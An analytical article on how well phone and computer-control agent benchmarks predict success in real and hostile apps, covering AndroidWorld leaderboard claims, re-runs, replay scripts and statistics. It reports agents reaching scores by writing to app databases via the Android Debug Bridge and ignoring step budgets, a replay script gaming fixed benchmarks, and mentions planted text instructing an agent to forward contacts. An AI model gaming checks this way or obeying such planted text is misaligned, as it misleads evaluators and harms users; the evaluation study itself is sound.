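# How well device-control agent benchmarks predict performance in real and hostile apps

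## What device-control agents do and how a benchmark can differ from use

A device-control agent is a language-model system that operates a phone, computer or website through the screen. The user makes a request in ordinary language, and the agent taps, clicks, swipes and types until it reports that the task is complete. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt passed. The main result is the success rate, the share of attempts that pass.

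Several agents now score near or above the human baseline on standard benchmarks. But someone deciding whether to let an agent move money or book a clinic appointment needs to know how often it would succeed in the apps on their own phone. Companies redesign those apps, adverts and permission requests interrupt them, and strangers write some of the text in them. How well a benchmark score predicts success in those apps depends on what the benchmark holds fixed.

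### One task, step by step

In one task from *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of everyday phone tasks, the agent must create a calendar event with a given date, hour, title, description and length. Before the run, the benchmark software resets the phone, including its clock, to a known state, and the agent then works in a loop.

Each turn begins with an observation, which in this benchmark consists of a screenshot and an accessibility tree (a structured text list of the elements on the screen). Each entry gives an element's text, its position and whether it responds to a tap. Some agents use only the screenshot, and others use only the list.

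The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, combines the observation with the user's request, the permitted actions and a summary of earlier steps. The model returns a decision, such as pressing the button that adds an event. That decision must then be grounded, which means matching "the add button" to a particular element or a pair of coordinates. M3A, the agent that Rawles and colleagues built for their own tests, identifies elements by number. In one version, the scaffold draws a numbered box around every element in the screenshot, and the model answers with an action type and a number. Other agents produce coordinates directly. An agent can make the right decision but ground it badly, for example by tapping the day next to the one it meant to select in a calendar.

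The scaffold carries out the tap, waits for the display to stop changing and captures the new screen. M3A then calls the model again to compare the screens before and after, and adds to the history a short note on whether the action worked. The loop repeats for the title, the date, the hour and the save button until the agent declares the task complete or reaches the step limit, which is typically twice the number of steps human annotators needed.

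The last part is the verifier, the program, person or model that decides whether the task succeeded. Here it is a program that looks for an event with the requested details and doesn't check how the agent got there. Such a check can miss other things the agent did. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) points out that a verifier looking only for the requested change would pass an agent that bought the right flight but also gave the user's card details to a third party. The *OpenApps* verifier compares the full state of the app with the state it should be in.

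### Emulators, recordings and interactive tests

Researchers usually run these tests on an emulator, a program that reproduces a phone on a computer. Rawles and colleagues use an emulated Pixel 6 with fixed versions of apps that need no login and keep their data on the device. These choices make runs repeatable and give the verifier access to the app's data. They also limit which apps can be tested, and *MobiBench* (2025) describes most interactive benchmarks as confined to a small set of open-source or tightly controlled apps.

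In a recorded test, also called a static test, researchers save the screens from a person doing a task and ask the agent for its next action at each one. The score is how often the agent's action matches the person's. These tests need no running phone and few resources, and they are easy to scale, but phone tasks rarely have a single correct path. *MobiBench* counts an average of 2.95 valid actions at each step, so an agent may lose marks for a valid action, such as opening the event form by tapping the day when the person tapped the add button.

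The more serious problem is how a recorded test handles mistakes. Suppose the agent picks the wrong date on the third screen. In a live app, the form would now show the wrong date, and the agent would have to notice and correct it. In the recording, the fourth screen shows the right date because the person chose it. The test counts one error and continues from a state the agent never reached. A static score therefore doesn't measure whether an agent can recover from its mistakes, which is one reason *OpenMobile* (Cheng, Li et al., 2026) evaluates its agents only on interactive benchmarks.

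In *UI-S1*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that agents' scores on AndroidControl-High, a recorded test, accounted for less than half of the variation in their AndroidWorld scores (R² of 0.470). They then designed a test on recorded screens that kept the agent's own earlier outputs in its history and stopped at the first mismatch with the recording. With this test, the R² rose to 0.934. Because it stops at the first mismatch, it cannot show whether an agent could recover after leaving the recorded path.

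Interactive tests can have a related weakness when every run begins from the same state. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) also call these benchmarks static, even though their apps actually run. They wrote a script of about one megabyte that replays a successful sequence of taps without reading the screen. On 96 tasks from *MobileWorld* (2025), a phone benchmark, the script succeeded 41.5% of the time, compared with 32.7% for the model that had supplied the recordings. On DigiWorld, their own benchmark, which varies the data, visual theme and starting screen, the script succeeded 6.9% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the model that had supplied its recordings. They call the demonstration purposely extreme, and it isn't evidence that commercial agents work by replay, but it shows that a program can score well from a fixed start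 without reading the screen.

### Defining the gap

Let an environment *e* be a task together with everything the agent meets while doing it: the app and its version, the data already in it, the display settings, the interruptions. Let *s(e)* be the probability that a given agent succeeds there. A benchmark draws its environments from one distribution, *P*, and real use draws them from another, *Q*. Then:

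- success under benchmark conditions, S(P), is the average of *s(e)* over environments drawn from *P*;
- success under conditions of use, S(Q), is the average of *s(e)* over environments drawn from *Q*;
- the gap is S(P) − S(Q).

Ullrich and colleagues similarly treat a fixed app version as one distribution and deployment as a mixture of many. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time in a light colour theme and 50% of the time in a dark one. A benchmark that uses only the light theme would give it a score of 90%. If half of users use the dark theme, success in use is 70%, a gap of 20 points, although the agent has not changed. *Q* also differs between users, so a retired teacher who reads in very large type and a courier who gets notifications all day will get different results from the same agent.

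A benchmark can predict how agents rank without predicting how often they succeed. If every agent scored 20 points lower outside the benchmark, its scores would overstate their success rates but still identify the best agent. The test that Lu and colleagues designed shows a similar pattern. Its scores track AndroidWorld scores closely, but their UI-S1-7B agent completes 16.3% of tasks on the test and 34.0% on AndroidWorld.

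Agents' rankings can also change between benchmarks, and a near-tie on one can hide a large difference in ability on another. Cheng and colleagues list three agents of similar size, UI-Venus-1.5, MobileAgent-v3.5 and MAI-UI, at 73.7%, 71.6% and 70.7% on AndroidWorld. On the harder MobileWorld, which has longer tasks that cross between apps, the same three score 17.1%, 33.3% and 27.5%, so the AndroidWorld leader comes last. Its 2.1-point lead on AndroidWorld was only two or three tasks out of 116, but the 16-point gap between first and last on MobileWorld is far harder to attribute to chance.

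### How use departs from the test

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which an agent is tested and those in which it is later used. The calendar task illustrates the main kinds.

| Kind of shift | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| New apps | The user books appointments in a clinic's own app, which no benchmark includes |
| Changed appearance or content | The calendar is in dark mode |
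| Interruptions and faults | A request to rate the app covers the save button |
| Change over time | An update moves the add button into a menu |
| Longer and vaguer tasks | "Find an evening that suits everyone and sort out dinner" |
| Hostile content | An invitation contains text instructing the agent to forward the user's contacts |

Dark mode, a prompt to rate the app or a moved button doesn't change the user's goal, so researchers can compare the same task with and without the change. A new app or a vaguer request from the user usually changes the task too, so any comparison mixes the agent's robustness with the task's difficulty. Attackers choose hostile content, the subject of *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025), to make the agent misbehave. Because they can look for the conditions in which the agent does worst, its average performance under typical conditions is a weak guide to its performance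 under attack.

### Small errors over many steps

Modest changes in conditions can greatly reduce an agent's success rate because tasks have many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any error is fatal, it completes an *n*-step task with probability *p* to the power *n*. At 98% accuracy per step, it would complete about 82% of 10-step tasks and 55% of 30-step tasks. If its accuracy per step fell to 95%, those rates would fall to about 60% and 21%.

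Real errors are not independent, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate success. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) deliberately disturbed AndroidWorld tasks. When a tap failed to register, agents tended to repeat it, so the error was not fatal and the formula underestimates success. When a changed layout had moved the target, agents often kept tapping the old position, and a single grounding error used up many steps. Some agents closed a pop-up correctly but then resumed the wrong part of the task or stopped early.

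Errors also cluster by task. In the DigiWorld results of D'Oro and colleagues, agents failed every time in about 68% of configurations and succeeded every time in about 32%. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, far more configurations would have mixed results. Multiplying step success rates together shows how small error rates compound, but it is a poor way to forecast task completion from a step score on a recorded test.

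### Comparing two scores

The drop is the clean success rate minus the disturbed one, in percentage points. The relative drop is that difference divided by the clean rate. A fall from 80% to 60% is 20 points and a fall from 40% to 30% is 10, but both agents lose a quarter of their successes. The drop in points gives the number of extra failures per hundred tasks, which matters to a user. The relative drop allows for a weak agent having fewer successes to lose, which Liu and colleagues also caution about in their results.

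Both calculations assume that the two scores are comparable, but scores from different benchmarks often aren't. On *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a Chinese phone benchmark, the agent Mobile-Agent-V2 scored 46.45% on base tasks and 3.33% on long-horizon tasks. The long-horizon tasks require more work, so the drop alone doesn't show that the agent generalises poorly. The long-horizon score also rises to 19.26% if it includes the parts of each task that the agent completed. Some benchmark tasks may even be impossible. D'Oro and colleagues found eight shopping tasks in MobileWorld that every model failed on every run, apparently because of a broken mechanism in the app.

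Training can also transfer to another benchmark even when the score there remains low. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on data gathered in AndroidWorld's apps, and its MobileWorld score rose from 9.4% to 17.7%.

A paired test removes much of this ambiguity by running the same agent on the same tasks in clean and disturbed conditions, which keeps task difficulty constant. Liu and colleagues attach one fixed disturbance to each task and give every agent the same pairs, so no agent gets easier disturbances than another.

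Pairing shows which tasks changed as well as how many. If success on 100 tasks falls from 80 to 70, the agent may have lost 15 tasks and gained 5, or lost 30 and gained 20. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) uses McNemar's test to tell such cases apart. The test squares the difference between losses and gains and divides by their sum. The first case gives 5, above the usual threshold of 3.84 for statistical significance, while the second gives 2, which chance could easily produce. A paired test still covers only the disturbances its designers thought of. The disturbed task also has to remain feasible, because an extra dialog uses up steps and a tight step limit can turn a slow success into a failure.

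### Repeated attempts and pass@k

An agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. Many papers therefore report pass@k, the share of tasks solved in at least one of *k* attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Researchers estimate this from *N* runs with *c* successes by calculating the share of all groups of *k* runs that include a success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) writes this share as 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that creates the calendar event in two runs out of ten has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@3 of 53%.

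Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, can favour the less dependable agent. If one agent always solves the same half of the tasks and another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, both have a pass@1 of 50%. On pass@3, the first stays at 50% while the second reaches 87.5%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) sets pass@k beside a stricter measure, pass^k, which requires all *k* attempts to succeed. With three attempts, the first agent still scores 50% on this measure, but the second scores 12.5%. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that a strong agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

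Pass@k came from code generation, where a programmer can run several candidate programs in isolation and keep one that works. D'Oro and colleagues object that an agent's failed attempt changes the app. It may create a duplicate event or send someone an invitation, and the user can't reset the app to undo it. They also prove that if a benchmark is deterministic and always starts from the same state, an agent's pass@k equals the expected score of a script that saves one successful run out of *k* and replays it blindly.

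Pass@k is useful for showing developers which solutions an agent can already produce but does not produce consistently. Readers comparing agents need to check whether each score is pass@1 or pass@k. Cheng and colleagues report that their larger agent scores 64.7% for pass@1 and 78.0% for pass@3 on AndroidWorld. UI-Venus-1.5 scores 73.7% for pass@1, so their agent is nine points behind on the same metric but appears about four points ahead if its pass@3 score is used instead.

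## What a high AndroidWorld score measures

AndroidWorld is the standard interactive benchmark for phone agents. By November 2026, developers had claimed perfect scores for five systems, compared with a human baseline of 80%. Researchers who re-ran some of the leading agents, usually with a different model or stricter limits, got much lower scores.

### How the benchmark generates a task

AndroidWorld has 116 task templates across 20 apps, including a calendar, a recipe manager, an expense tracker and a map. Each template is a request with blanks that the software fills before a run with randomly generated names, phone numbers, dates and other values. A number called the seed determines these values, so reusing a seed repeats the same task instances and changing it generates new ones. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts 61 easy tasks, 36 medium and 19 hard.

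The rest of the setting stays fixed. Every run uses the same emulated Pixel 6 and Android 13 image, and the verifier inspects the state of the device. D'Oro and colleagues say the tasks vary along a single axis, because the values in the request change but the visual theme and the app's starting data do not vary independently. Random values stop an agent from passing by repeating a memorised phone number, but they don't test whether it can cope with a redesigned calendar or a phone that already holds three years of appointments. Some templates, such as the one for turning screen brightness to maximum, have almost nothing to vary.

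The checking programs also have quirks, and *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) lists several. One calendar task asks for the first event after a given time, such as 3pm, but the answer marked correct is the event that starts at exactly 3pm. An expense task asks the agent to log the transactions that a text file marks as reimbursable. That mark is part of each transaction's note, but the checker accepts only the note without it, so an agent that copies the notes exactly always fails. An agent can read these requests as a careful person would and still fail, so the last few points of a near-perfect score depend on learning the checker's conventions.

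### Reported scores, 2025 to 2026

Scores rose quickly during 2025. Favreau and colleagues list a reported score of 59.5% early in the year for V-Droid, an agent that checks candidate actions before taking one. By autumn, MobileRL-9B, a single model trained by trial and error on phone tasks, had reached 80.2%, level with the human baseline. In October, the company AGI, Inc. reported 97.4% for its agent AGI-0.

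On 9 November 2026, the public leaderboard listed FluizAI, Kirk Engine, MobileRun, AGI-0 and agent-qa at 100%. Developers submit their own scores, and each of the five perfect scores comes from a single trial. The only source for AGI-0's score is a note on the leaderboard, and according to that note the agent's models had trained on tasks from AndroidWorld. MobileUseAgent is listed at 97.4%, but Favreau and colleagues could find no published report for it, and the developer's own document for the underlying model gives 70.7%.

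Every entry above 90% on the AndroidWorld leaderboard is a scaffold with several components. The best result from a model working alone, with one call per step, is MobileRL-9B's 80.2%.

### How one system reached 100%

Favreau and colleagues describe how their own system, built at the company Minitap, scored 100% on AndroidWorld. It divides the work among five language-model agents. One breaks the request into subgoals, another tracks progress on them, a third handles the captured state of the phone, a fourth decides what to do next, and the fifth turns that decision into taps and typing. Ordinary code checks typed text by reading it back from the screen and looks for signs that the agent is stuck in a loop. Before the task ends, another model call checks each requirement in the request against the phone's current state.

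This initial version averaged 83.2% over two seeds. The developers then revised it through 27 rounds of testing on AndroidWorld, using 12 seeds. They added rules such as reading a whole list before counting its items, and including an item that falls exactly on a limit unless the request contains the word "strictly". A few rules apply only to requests with certain wording, such as a route through named places. The developers addressed the expense task described above with a rule to leave selection marks out of copied notes. The initial system failed that task in all 24 attempts across its configurations, and the final one passed it in all three.

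The final test used three new seeds that had been declared in advance and never used in development. The system succeeded in 341 of 348 runs, an average success rate of 98.0%. It solved 94.0% of tasks on all three attempts and every task at least once, so its pass@3 score was 100%.

The developers tuned the design on the same 116 templates, though with different names and dates. Testing with new seeds guards against memorised values, but it doesn't measure how the system handles kinds of task it wasn't tuned for. Favreau and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a bias towards this benchmark. They also tested the system on MobileMiniWoB++, a set of short web tasks that they kept out of development. The revisions raised success there by 7.1 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +14.7), so some of the improvement probably carried over. The final system succeeded about 78% of the time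 on the 62 tasks in that set that people complete every time.

The test conditions were also looser than AndroidWorld's rules. The benchmark gives each task a step budget, but the Minitap system ran each task inside what the benchmark counted as a single step, so the budget never applied. In 35 of the 341 successful runs, the agent used more taps, swipes and other device actions than the budget allows. If those runs had counted as failures, the average success rate would have been about 88%. This correction is rough, because an agent held to the budget might behave differently.

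### What happened on re-running

Coati is an agent installed on the phone as an ordinary app. Ying and colleagues used an early trial, in which it scored 72.4%, to find and fix faults. They then ran it three times on the full benchmark with the same model, emulator and seed, and it scored 89.7%, 87.1% and 82.8%. It solved 95 tasks every time, so all the variation came from the other 21, of which it solved about nine in the best trial and one in the worst. If they had stopped after the first of these trials, they could have reported a score about seven points higher than the third.

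Scores can vary more between runs with different seeds. The initial Minitap system scored 78.4% on one seed and 87.9% on the next. Fourteen tasks succeeded only on the second seed and three only on the first, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's statistic was 7.1, against a threshold of 3.84). The new names and dates may not fully explain the higher score, because the result also changed for the brightness task, which contains neither.

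Ying and colleagues also ran three competing agents on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model Coati used. Artemis, an open-source agent from Google, fell from a published 99.1% to an average of 77.6%. FinalRun fell from 97.4% to 59.9%, and Midscene from 93.1% to 59.1%. Ying and colleagues attribute the drops to two rules they enforced. The first was the official step budget, which is about ten steps for a simple task. The released agents plan for up to roughly 120 steps, and most of the failures were runs that hit the limit. The second rule required agents to work through the screen. Some of the published successes had come from writing directly to an app's private database through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool for controlling a phone from a computer.

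Both choices are reasonable for a phone assistant, since a user can't give an installed app that kind of database access. But Ying and colleagues built the agent that came first, and they present the figures as a controlled comparison under their own rules, not a reproduction of the published scores. They believe the change of model explains little of the gap, because one near-perfect leaderboard entry used a model of a similar class. That entry is weak evidence about the other agents, since developers had tuned each one around a particular model.

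In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) re-measured many more agents while building a test of recovery from mistakes. They ran all of the agents in Docker, software that packages a program with its environment so that it can run on different machines, and ran some on an ordinary emulator as well. The table shows some of their results.

| Agent | Published (%) | Emulator (%) | Docker (%) |
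|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.6 | 48.3 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 54.3 | 48.3 | 23.3 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 69.4 | 75.9 | 66.4 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7 | 61.2 | 51.7 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3-32B | 73.3 | 68.1 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.9 | not run | 54.3 |
| FinalRun | 97.4 | not run | 71.6 |

Of the 21 agents with both a published score and a Docker score, 20 did worse in Docker. Something about the Docker set-up seems to have lowered many of the scores. Fourteen of these agents also have an emulator score. On the emulator, eight of them fell short of their published score and six exceeded it, while in Docker 13 of the same 14 fell short. The emulator results therefore don't support inflated reporting by developers as a general explanation.

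The fall of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B from 48.3% to 23.3% is harder to explain. Ordinary variation between runs probably isn't the cause. Lim and colleagues ran six other models four times each in Docker, and none varied by more than 5.2 points. Docker alone doesn't explain the fall, since the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B gained six points there. The model also solved 21 of 80 tasks when it took over after another agent's mistake, but only 11 of the same tasks in its clean Docker run. Most models do better in the clean run, so this model's clean run may have had a fault. Until someone identifies the cause, the 23.3% is poor evidence about either the model or Docker.

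Lim and colleagues could not make every run identical, even with the same software image, apps and seeds. The emulator may capture a screen halfway through an animation. Earlier tasks leave traces, such as the order of recently used files, and a model that serves many requests at once can produce slightly different outputs for the same input. But two of the six models each completed the same number of tasks in all four runs, so scores vary more for some agents than for others.

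### Sampling error on 116 tasks

The small number of tasks adds further uncertainty. If the 116 tasks were independent draws from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of a success rate *p* would be the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/116. For a score of 80%, this is 3.7 points, and extending 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 87%. A score in the low or middle 80s from a single trial therefore doesn't establish that an agent outperforms people.

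The tasks aren't independent, because several use the same app. An agent that misreads the recipe form, for example, is likely to fail several recipe tasks. When failures cluster like this, the true margin of error is wider than 7 points. Comparing two agents task by task on the same tasks can give a more precise result than that margin suggests.

The formula also breaks down at a score of 100%, where it gives a margin of zero. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson score interval, which still works there. With *z* = 1.96, its centre is (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), and its half-width is [*z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*)] × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]. For 116 successes out of 116, the interval runs from 96.8% to 100%. A perfect score on one trial is thus strong evidence of a high success rate on tasks of this kind, if the developers didn't choose the trial after seeing the results or tune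 the agent on those instances.

### The case against fixed benchmarks

D'Oro and colleagues think such corrections are necessary but not enough. They argue that benchmark scores are misleading because the environments hardly change and the usual statistics ignore how the results are structured.

D'Oro and colleagues support their argument about environments with a script that replays recorded runs. On OSWorld it scored 71.1%, slightly above the 70.6% of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that supplied the recordings. On a deterministic benchmark with a fixed start, the script's expected score equals the model's pass@k, so with enough recorded attempts it could solve every task the model can ever solve. D'Oro and colleagues conclude that a score on a fixed benchmark mixes an agent's skill with its past exposure to successful runs, though they don't claim that the tasks are worthless.

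They did not run the script on AndroidWorld, where it would often fail because the task values are random. A recording that types one contact's number is useless when the next run requires a different one. This protection works only if the seed changes between runs. Using the same seed in every trial, as Ying and colleagues did, makes runs easier to compare but removes the one form of variation that AndroidWorld offers.

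D'Oro and colleagues set five requirements for a sound benchmark and rated ten existing ones against them, AndroidWorld included.

| Requirement | Meaning | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged verification | The checker reads the app's internal state and does not rely on screenshots or a model's judgement | Met |
| Realistic environments | Apps look and work like real products | Met |
| Integrity-checked configurations | Software confirms in advance that each task version is possible, consistent and not already done | Partly met |
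| Sandboxed execution | Nothing depends on live services, and the environment resets exactly | Met |
| Multifactorial variability | Data, appearance and starting screen vary independently | Partly met |

None of the ten benchmarks met all five requirements. D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld to meet them. It has 15 purpose-built Android apps for activities such as banking, shopping and travel. Its 387 task templates combine with roughly ten sets of data, ten visual themes and ten starting screens per app to give more than 3.2 million configurations. Software removes impossible configurations, such as a transfer larger than the account balance, before testing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.7%. Gemini 3 Pro's score was too close to Claude's to rank the two, and GPT-5.4 did clearly worse.

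Changing one factor while holding the others constant moved success rates by 9 to 21 points on average, depending on the factor and the model. Those figures probably overstate the effect of the environment, because an agent's results vary even when nothing changes. In a separate calculation based on three runs per configuration, D'Oro and colleagues attribute nearly all of the variation between configurations to this randomness. They estimate that the differences between the configurations themselves have a standard deviation of about 5 points.

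They recommend calculating a success rate for each app and then averaging across apps, so that an app with many tasks doesn't dominate the total. They estimate the uncertainty with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples, with replacement, the templates in each app, then the configurations of each template, then the repeated runs, and recalculates the score each time. The spread of the recalculated scores gives the confidence interval.

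In simulations based on DigiWorld results, a nominal 95% interval that resampled only the repeated runs contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised that to 56%, and adding templates raised it to 95%. Repeating a task makes an agent's result on it more certain but adds no information about other tasks. D'Oro and colleagues also simulated someone choosing between Claude and Gemini for each app. The better intervals cut the expected loss from choosing the wrong model from 9.8% to 6.0% by showing where the evidence was too weak to decide.

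The bootstrap never resamples apps, because D'Oro and colleagues treat their 15 apps as a chosen set rather than a random sample. Its intervals therefore describe performance on new tasks and settings in those apps, but not performance in other apps. The same would be true if someone applied the method to AndroidWorld's 20 apps.

### Which scaffold, model and environment

An AndroidWorld score measures a whole system, including both the model and the scaffold around it. Favreau and colleagues tested this on 90 of the tasks. Their initial system scored 53.3% with one agent doing every job and nearly all the other mechanisms switched on, and 79.4% with the work divided among five agents. When they kept the scaffold but replaced the decision-making model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, success fell to 10.0%. Lim and colleagues also found that the scaffold mattered. In their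 Docker tests, Gemini Flash 3.0 scored 49.1% with a simple prompt and 81.9% inside the MobileRun scaffold. MobileRun's 100% on the leaderboard used a different model, GPT-6 Astra.

An AndroidWorld score also depends on the environment build. In their final test, Favreau and colleagues ran only 13 of the 116 tasks on the standard emulator, with 87 on cloud emulators running Android 14 and 16 on Pixel 7 phones running Android 17. They also replaced relative dates such as "tomorrow" with calendar dates in some requests. These choices are sensible, and the phones make that part of the test more realistic, but the resulting 98.0% comes from a different test than a score on the standard emulator.

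A high average over several new seeds is good evidence that a particular scaffold and model can reliably complete AndroidWorld's 116 kinds of task in its 20 apps, under the test's step limit and environment. A single trial is weaker evidence, with a margin of error of at least 7 points for a score near 80%. The result doesn't carry over if either the scaffold or the model changes. AndroidWorld provides no estimate of performance in a banking app or a clinic's booking system, and the only way to get one is to test agents on commercial apps.

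## The same agents on commercial apps and real phones

*HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports seven agents' scores on both AndroidWorld and HyMobileWorld, the Hy Vision Team's own test on physical phones running live Chinese apps. All seven did worse on the phones, but some fell much further than others. UI-Venus 1.5, a model specialised for operating screens, fell from 77.6% to 9.7%, while Seed 2.0 Pro, a general-purpose model, fell from 71.5% to 44.7%. Anyone choosing between these two by their AndroidWorld scores would have picked the one that did worse on the phones.

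### HyMobileWorld's tasks and grading

HyMobileWorld has 150 tasks in ten areas of everyday phone use in China. Fifty take place in ordinary apps, 50 in mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one, such as WeChat) and 50 move between apps. The Hy Vision Team gives booking a restaurant in Chaoyang for tomorrow evening and sending the details to a friend as an example of a real user's request.

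Trained human annotators verify each run by reviewing the agent's actions and final output, without knowing which agent produced them. They pass a run only if the agent completed the whole request correctly, so an agent that books the right table but messages the wrong friend fails.

The evaluation section doesn't give the number of runs, but the two lowest scores, 9.7% and 12.3%, are probably averages, because neither corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 150. They would fit two runs per task, with 29 and 37 passes out of 300. In a single run of 150 independent tasks, a score near 42% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points.

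### Scores on AndroidWorld and HyMobileWorld

The last column is the AndroidWorld score minus the HyMobileWorld score. The tasks differ, so this isn't a paired comparison.

| Agent | Type | AndroidWorld (%) | HyMobileWorld (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyMobileAgent | Specialised | 82.6 | 42.0 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | General | 80.2 | 52.0 | 28.2 |
| UI-Venus 1.5 A3B | Specialised | 77.6 | 9.7 | 67.9 |
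| Seed 2.0 Pro | General | 71.5 | 44.7 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | General | 70.7 | 40.7 | 30.0 |
| MAI-UI 8B | Specialised | 70.7 | 12.3 | 58.4 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | General | 56.0 | 27.3 | 28.7 |

An eighth agent, AutoGLM 9B, scored 20.7% on HyMobileWorld but has no AndroidWorld score in the comparison.

The four general-purpose models finish in the same order on both tests, and each scores 27 to 30 points lower on the phones. The specialised agents account for the changes in ranking. UI-Venus drops from third to last. It led Claude by 22 points on AndroidWorld but trails it by 18 on the phones. HyMobileAgent drops from first to third, but it trails Seed 2.0 Pro by 2.7 points, or about four tasks, which is too small a difference to rank them.

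Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For these seven agents it is 0.43. With so few agents, it would need to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

The reversals show that HyMobileWorld differs from AndroidWorld in more than difficulty. Something about the new test must lower the scores of UI-Venus and MAI-UI more than those of the general models.

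### Longer tasks in substitute apps

MobileWorld runs in an emulator, as AndroidWorld does, but has different tasks. Its 201 tasks span 20 apps, and 62.2% of them involve more than one app, compared with 9.5% on AndroidWorld. An agent built on GPT-5 took an average of 27.8 steps per task, compared with 14.3 on AndroidWorld.

The benchmark includes shopping, social media and office messaging tasks, which AndroidWorld lacks. To avoid depending on companies' servers, it uses open-source substitutes: Mattermost for Slack, Mastodon for X, and a modified open-source shop for a commercial one. These run on self-hosted servers, so the verifier can check the database to see whether a message was sent.

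Another 45 tasks test whether the agent asks the user for missing information. One task is to email Kevin, whose address isn't on the phone. A second language model, GPT-4.1, plays the user and supplies the address if asked. *MobileWorld* describes a failed run in which the user wanted the driving distance from their hometown to Tianjin, and the agent assumed the hometown was Shanghai. Another 40 tasks require the agent to use both the screen and outside tools, such as a service that retrieves files from GitHub.

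When the benchmark appeared in December 2025, the best system paired GPT-5 with a separate grounding model and scored 51.7% overall. Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on tasks that needed only the screen (55.6% to 54.0%), but much lower on tasks with missing information (24.4% to 62.2%). On the latter, Gemini asked an average of 0.36 questions per task, compared with 1.11 for GPT-5. AndroidWorld has no tasks with missing information, so a high score there doesn't show whether an agent will ask or guess.

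Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, compared ten systems on AndroidWorld and on the 117 MobileWorld tasks that don't require the agent to ask questions or use outside tools. They ran seven of the systems themselves, three times each, using the same tasks and verifiers, and took scores for the other three from published results. Four of the seven they ran operate the phone by typing commands and never look at the screen.

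| System | Works through | Scores from | AndroidWorld (%) | MobileWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B | Screen | Published | 77.6 | 17.1 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | Commands | Re-run | 71.8 | 51.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | Screen | Published | 70.7 | 52.1 |
| mini-swe-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | Commands | Re-run | 70.7 | 43.6 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Screen | Re-run | 69.3 | 43.2 |
| MAI-UI-8B | Screen | Re-run | 68.1 | 26.3 |
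| Step-GUI-8B | Screen | Published | 67.7 | 16.1 |
| Terminus-2, GPT-5.3 Codex | Commands | Re-run | 63.2 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Screen | Re-run | 57.8 | 13.3 |
| Terminus-2, MiniMax M2.7 | Commands | Re-run | 55.2 | 16.8 |

For the seven systems that Gu and colleagues ran, the rank correlation between AndroidWorld and MobileWorld scores is 0.93, which is statistically significant even with seven pairs. AndroidWorld predicted the systems' order well but not their success rates, which were 20 to 45 points lower on MobileWorld. GUI-Owl's lead over MAI-UI grew from 1.2 points on AndroidWorld to 17 on MobileWorld.

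I would treat the 0.93 with some caution because the systems that work through commands aren't device-control agents in the sense used here. The three re-run agents that use the screen also stay in the same order, but three agents would do so by chance one time in six.

Adding the three published pairs lowers the correlation to 0.63, mostly because UI-Venus ranks first on one benchmark and seventh on the other. Two of those pairs are also uncertain, because Cheng and colleagues list the same MobileWorld scores, 17.1% and 16.1%, for smaller versions of UI-Venus-1.5 and Step-GUI. Either the different versions got identical scores or a score in one of the tables is listed under the wrong model.

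### Short tasks in live apps

Unlike MobileWorld, MobileBench-OL uses live commercial apps and mostly short tasks. Researchers at Xiaomi and two universities wrote 1,080 tasks for 80 Chinese apps and ran them on three physical phones. Its verifier uses rules to search the recorded screens and taps for evidence of success, such as a tap on the right button. People checked the verifier's results for one agent's runs and agreed with 97.5% of them. The verifier had failed 22 successful runs and passed 5 unsuccessful ones.

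Comparing two parts of the benchmark gives the best available estimate of how much worse agents do in unfamiliar apps. The base set has 310 tasks in 12 popular apps, and the long-tail set has 340 tasks in 68 less common ones. Both sets use the same phones, language and verification method, and their tasks are about equally long, taking a person 5.6 and 5.4 steps respectively. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best agent tested, scored 61.0% on the base set and 41.8% on the long-tail set. Six other agents that passed at least a fifth of the base tasks scored 6 to 15 points lower on the long-tail set.

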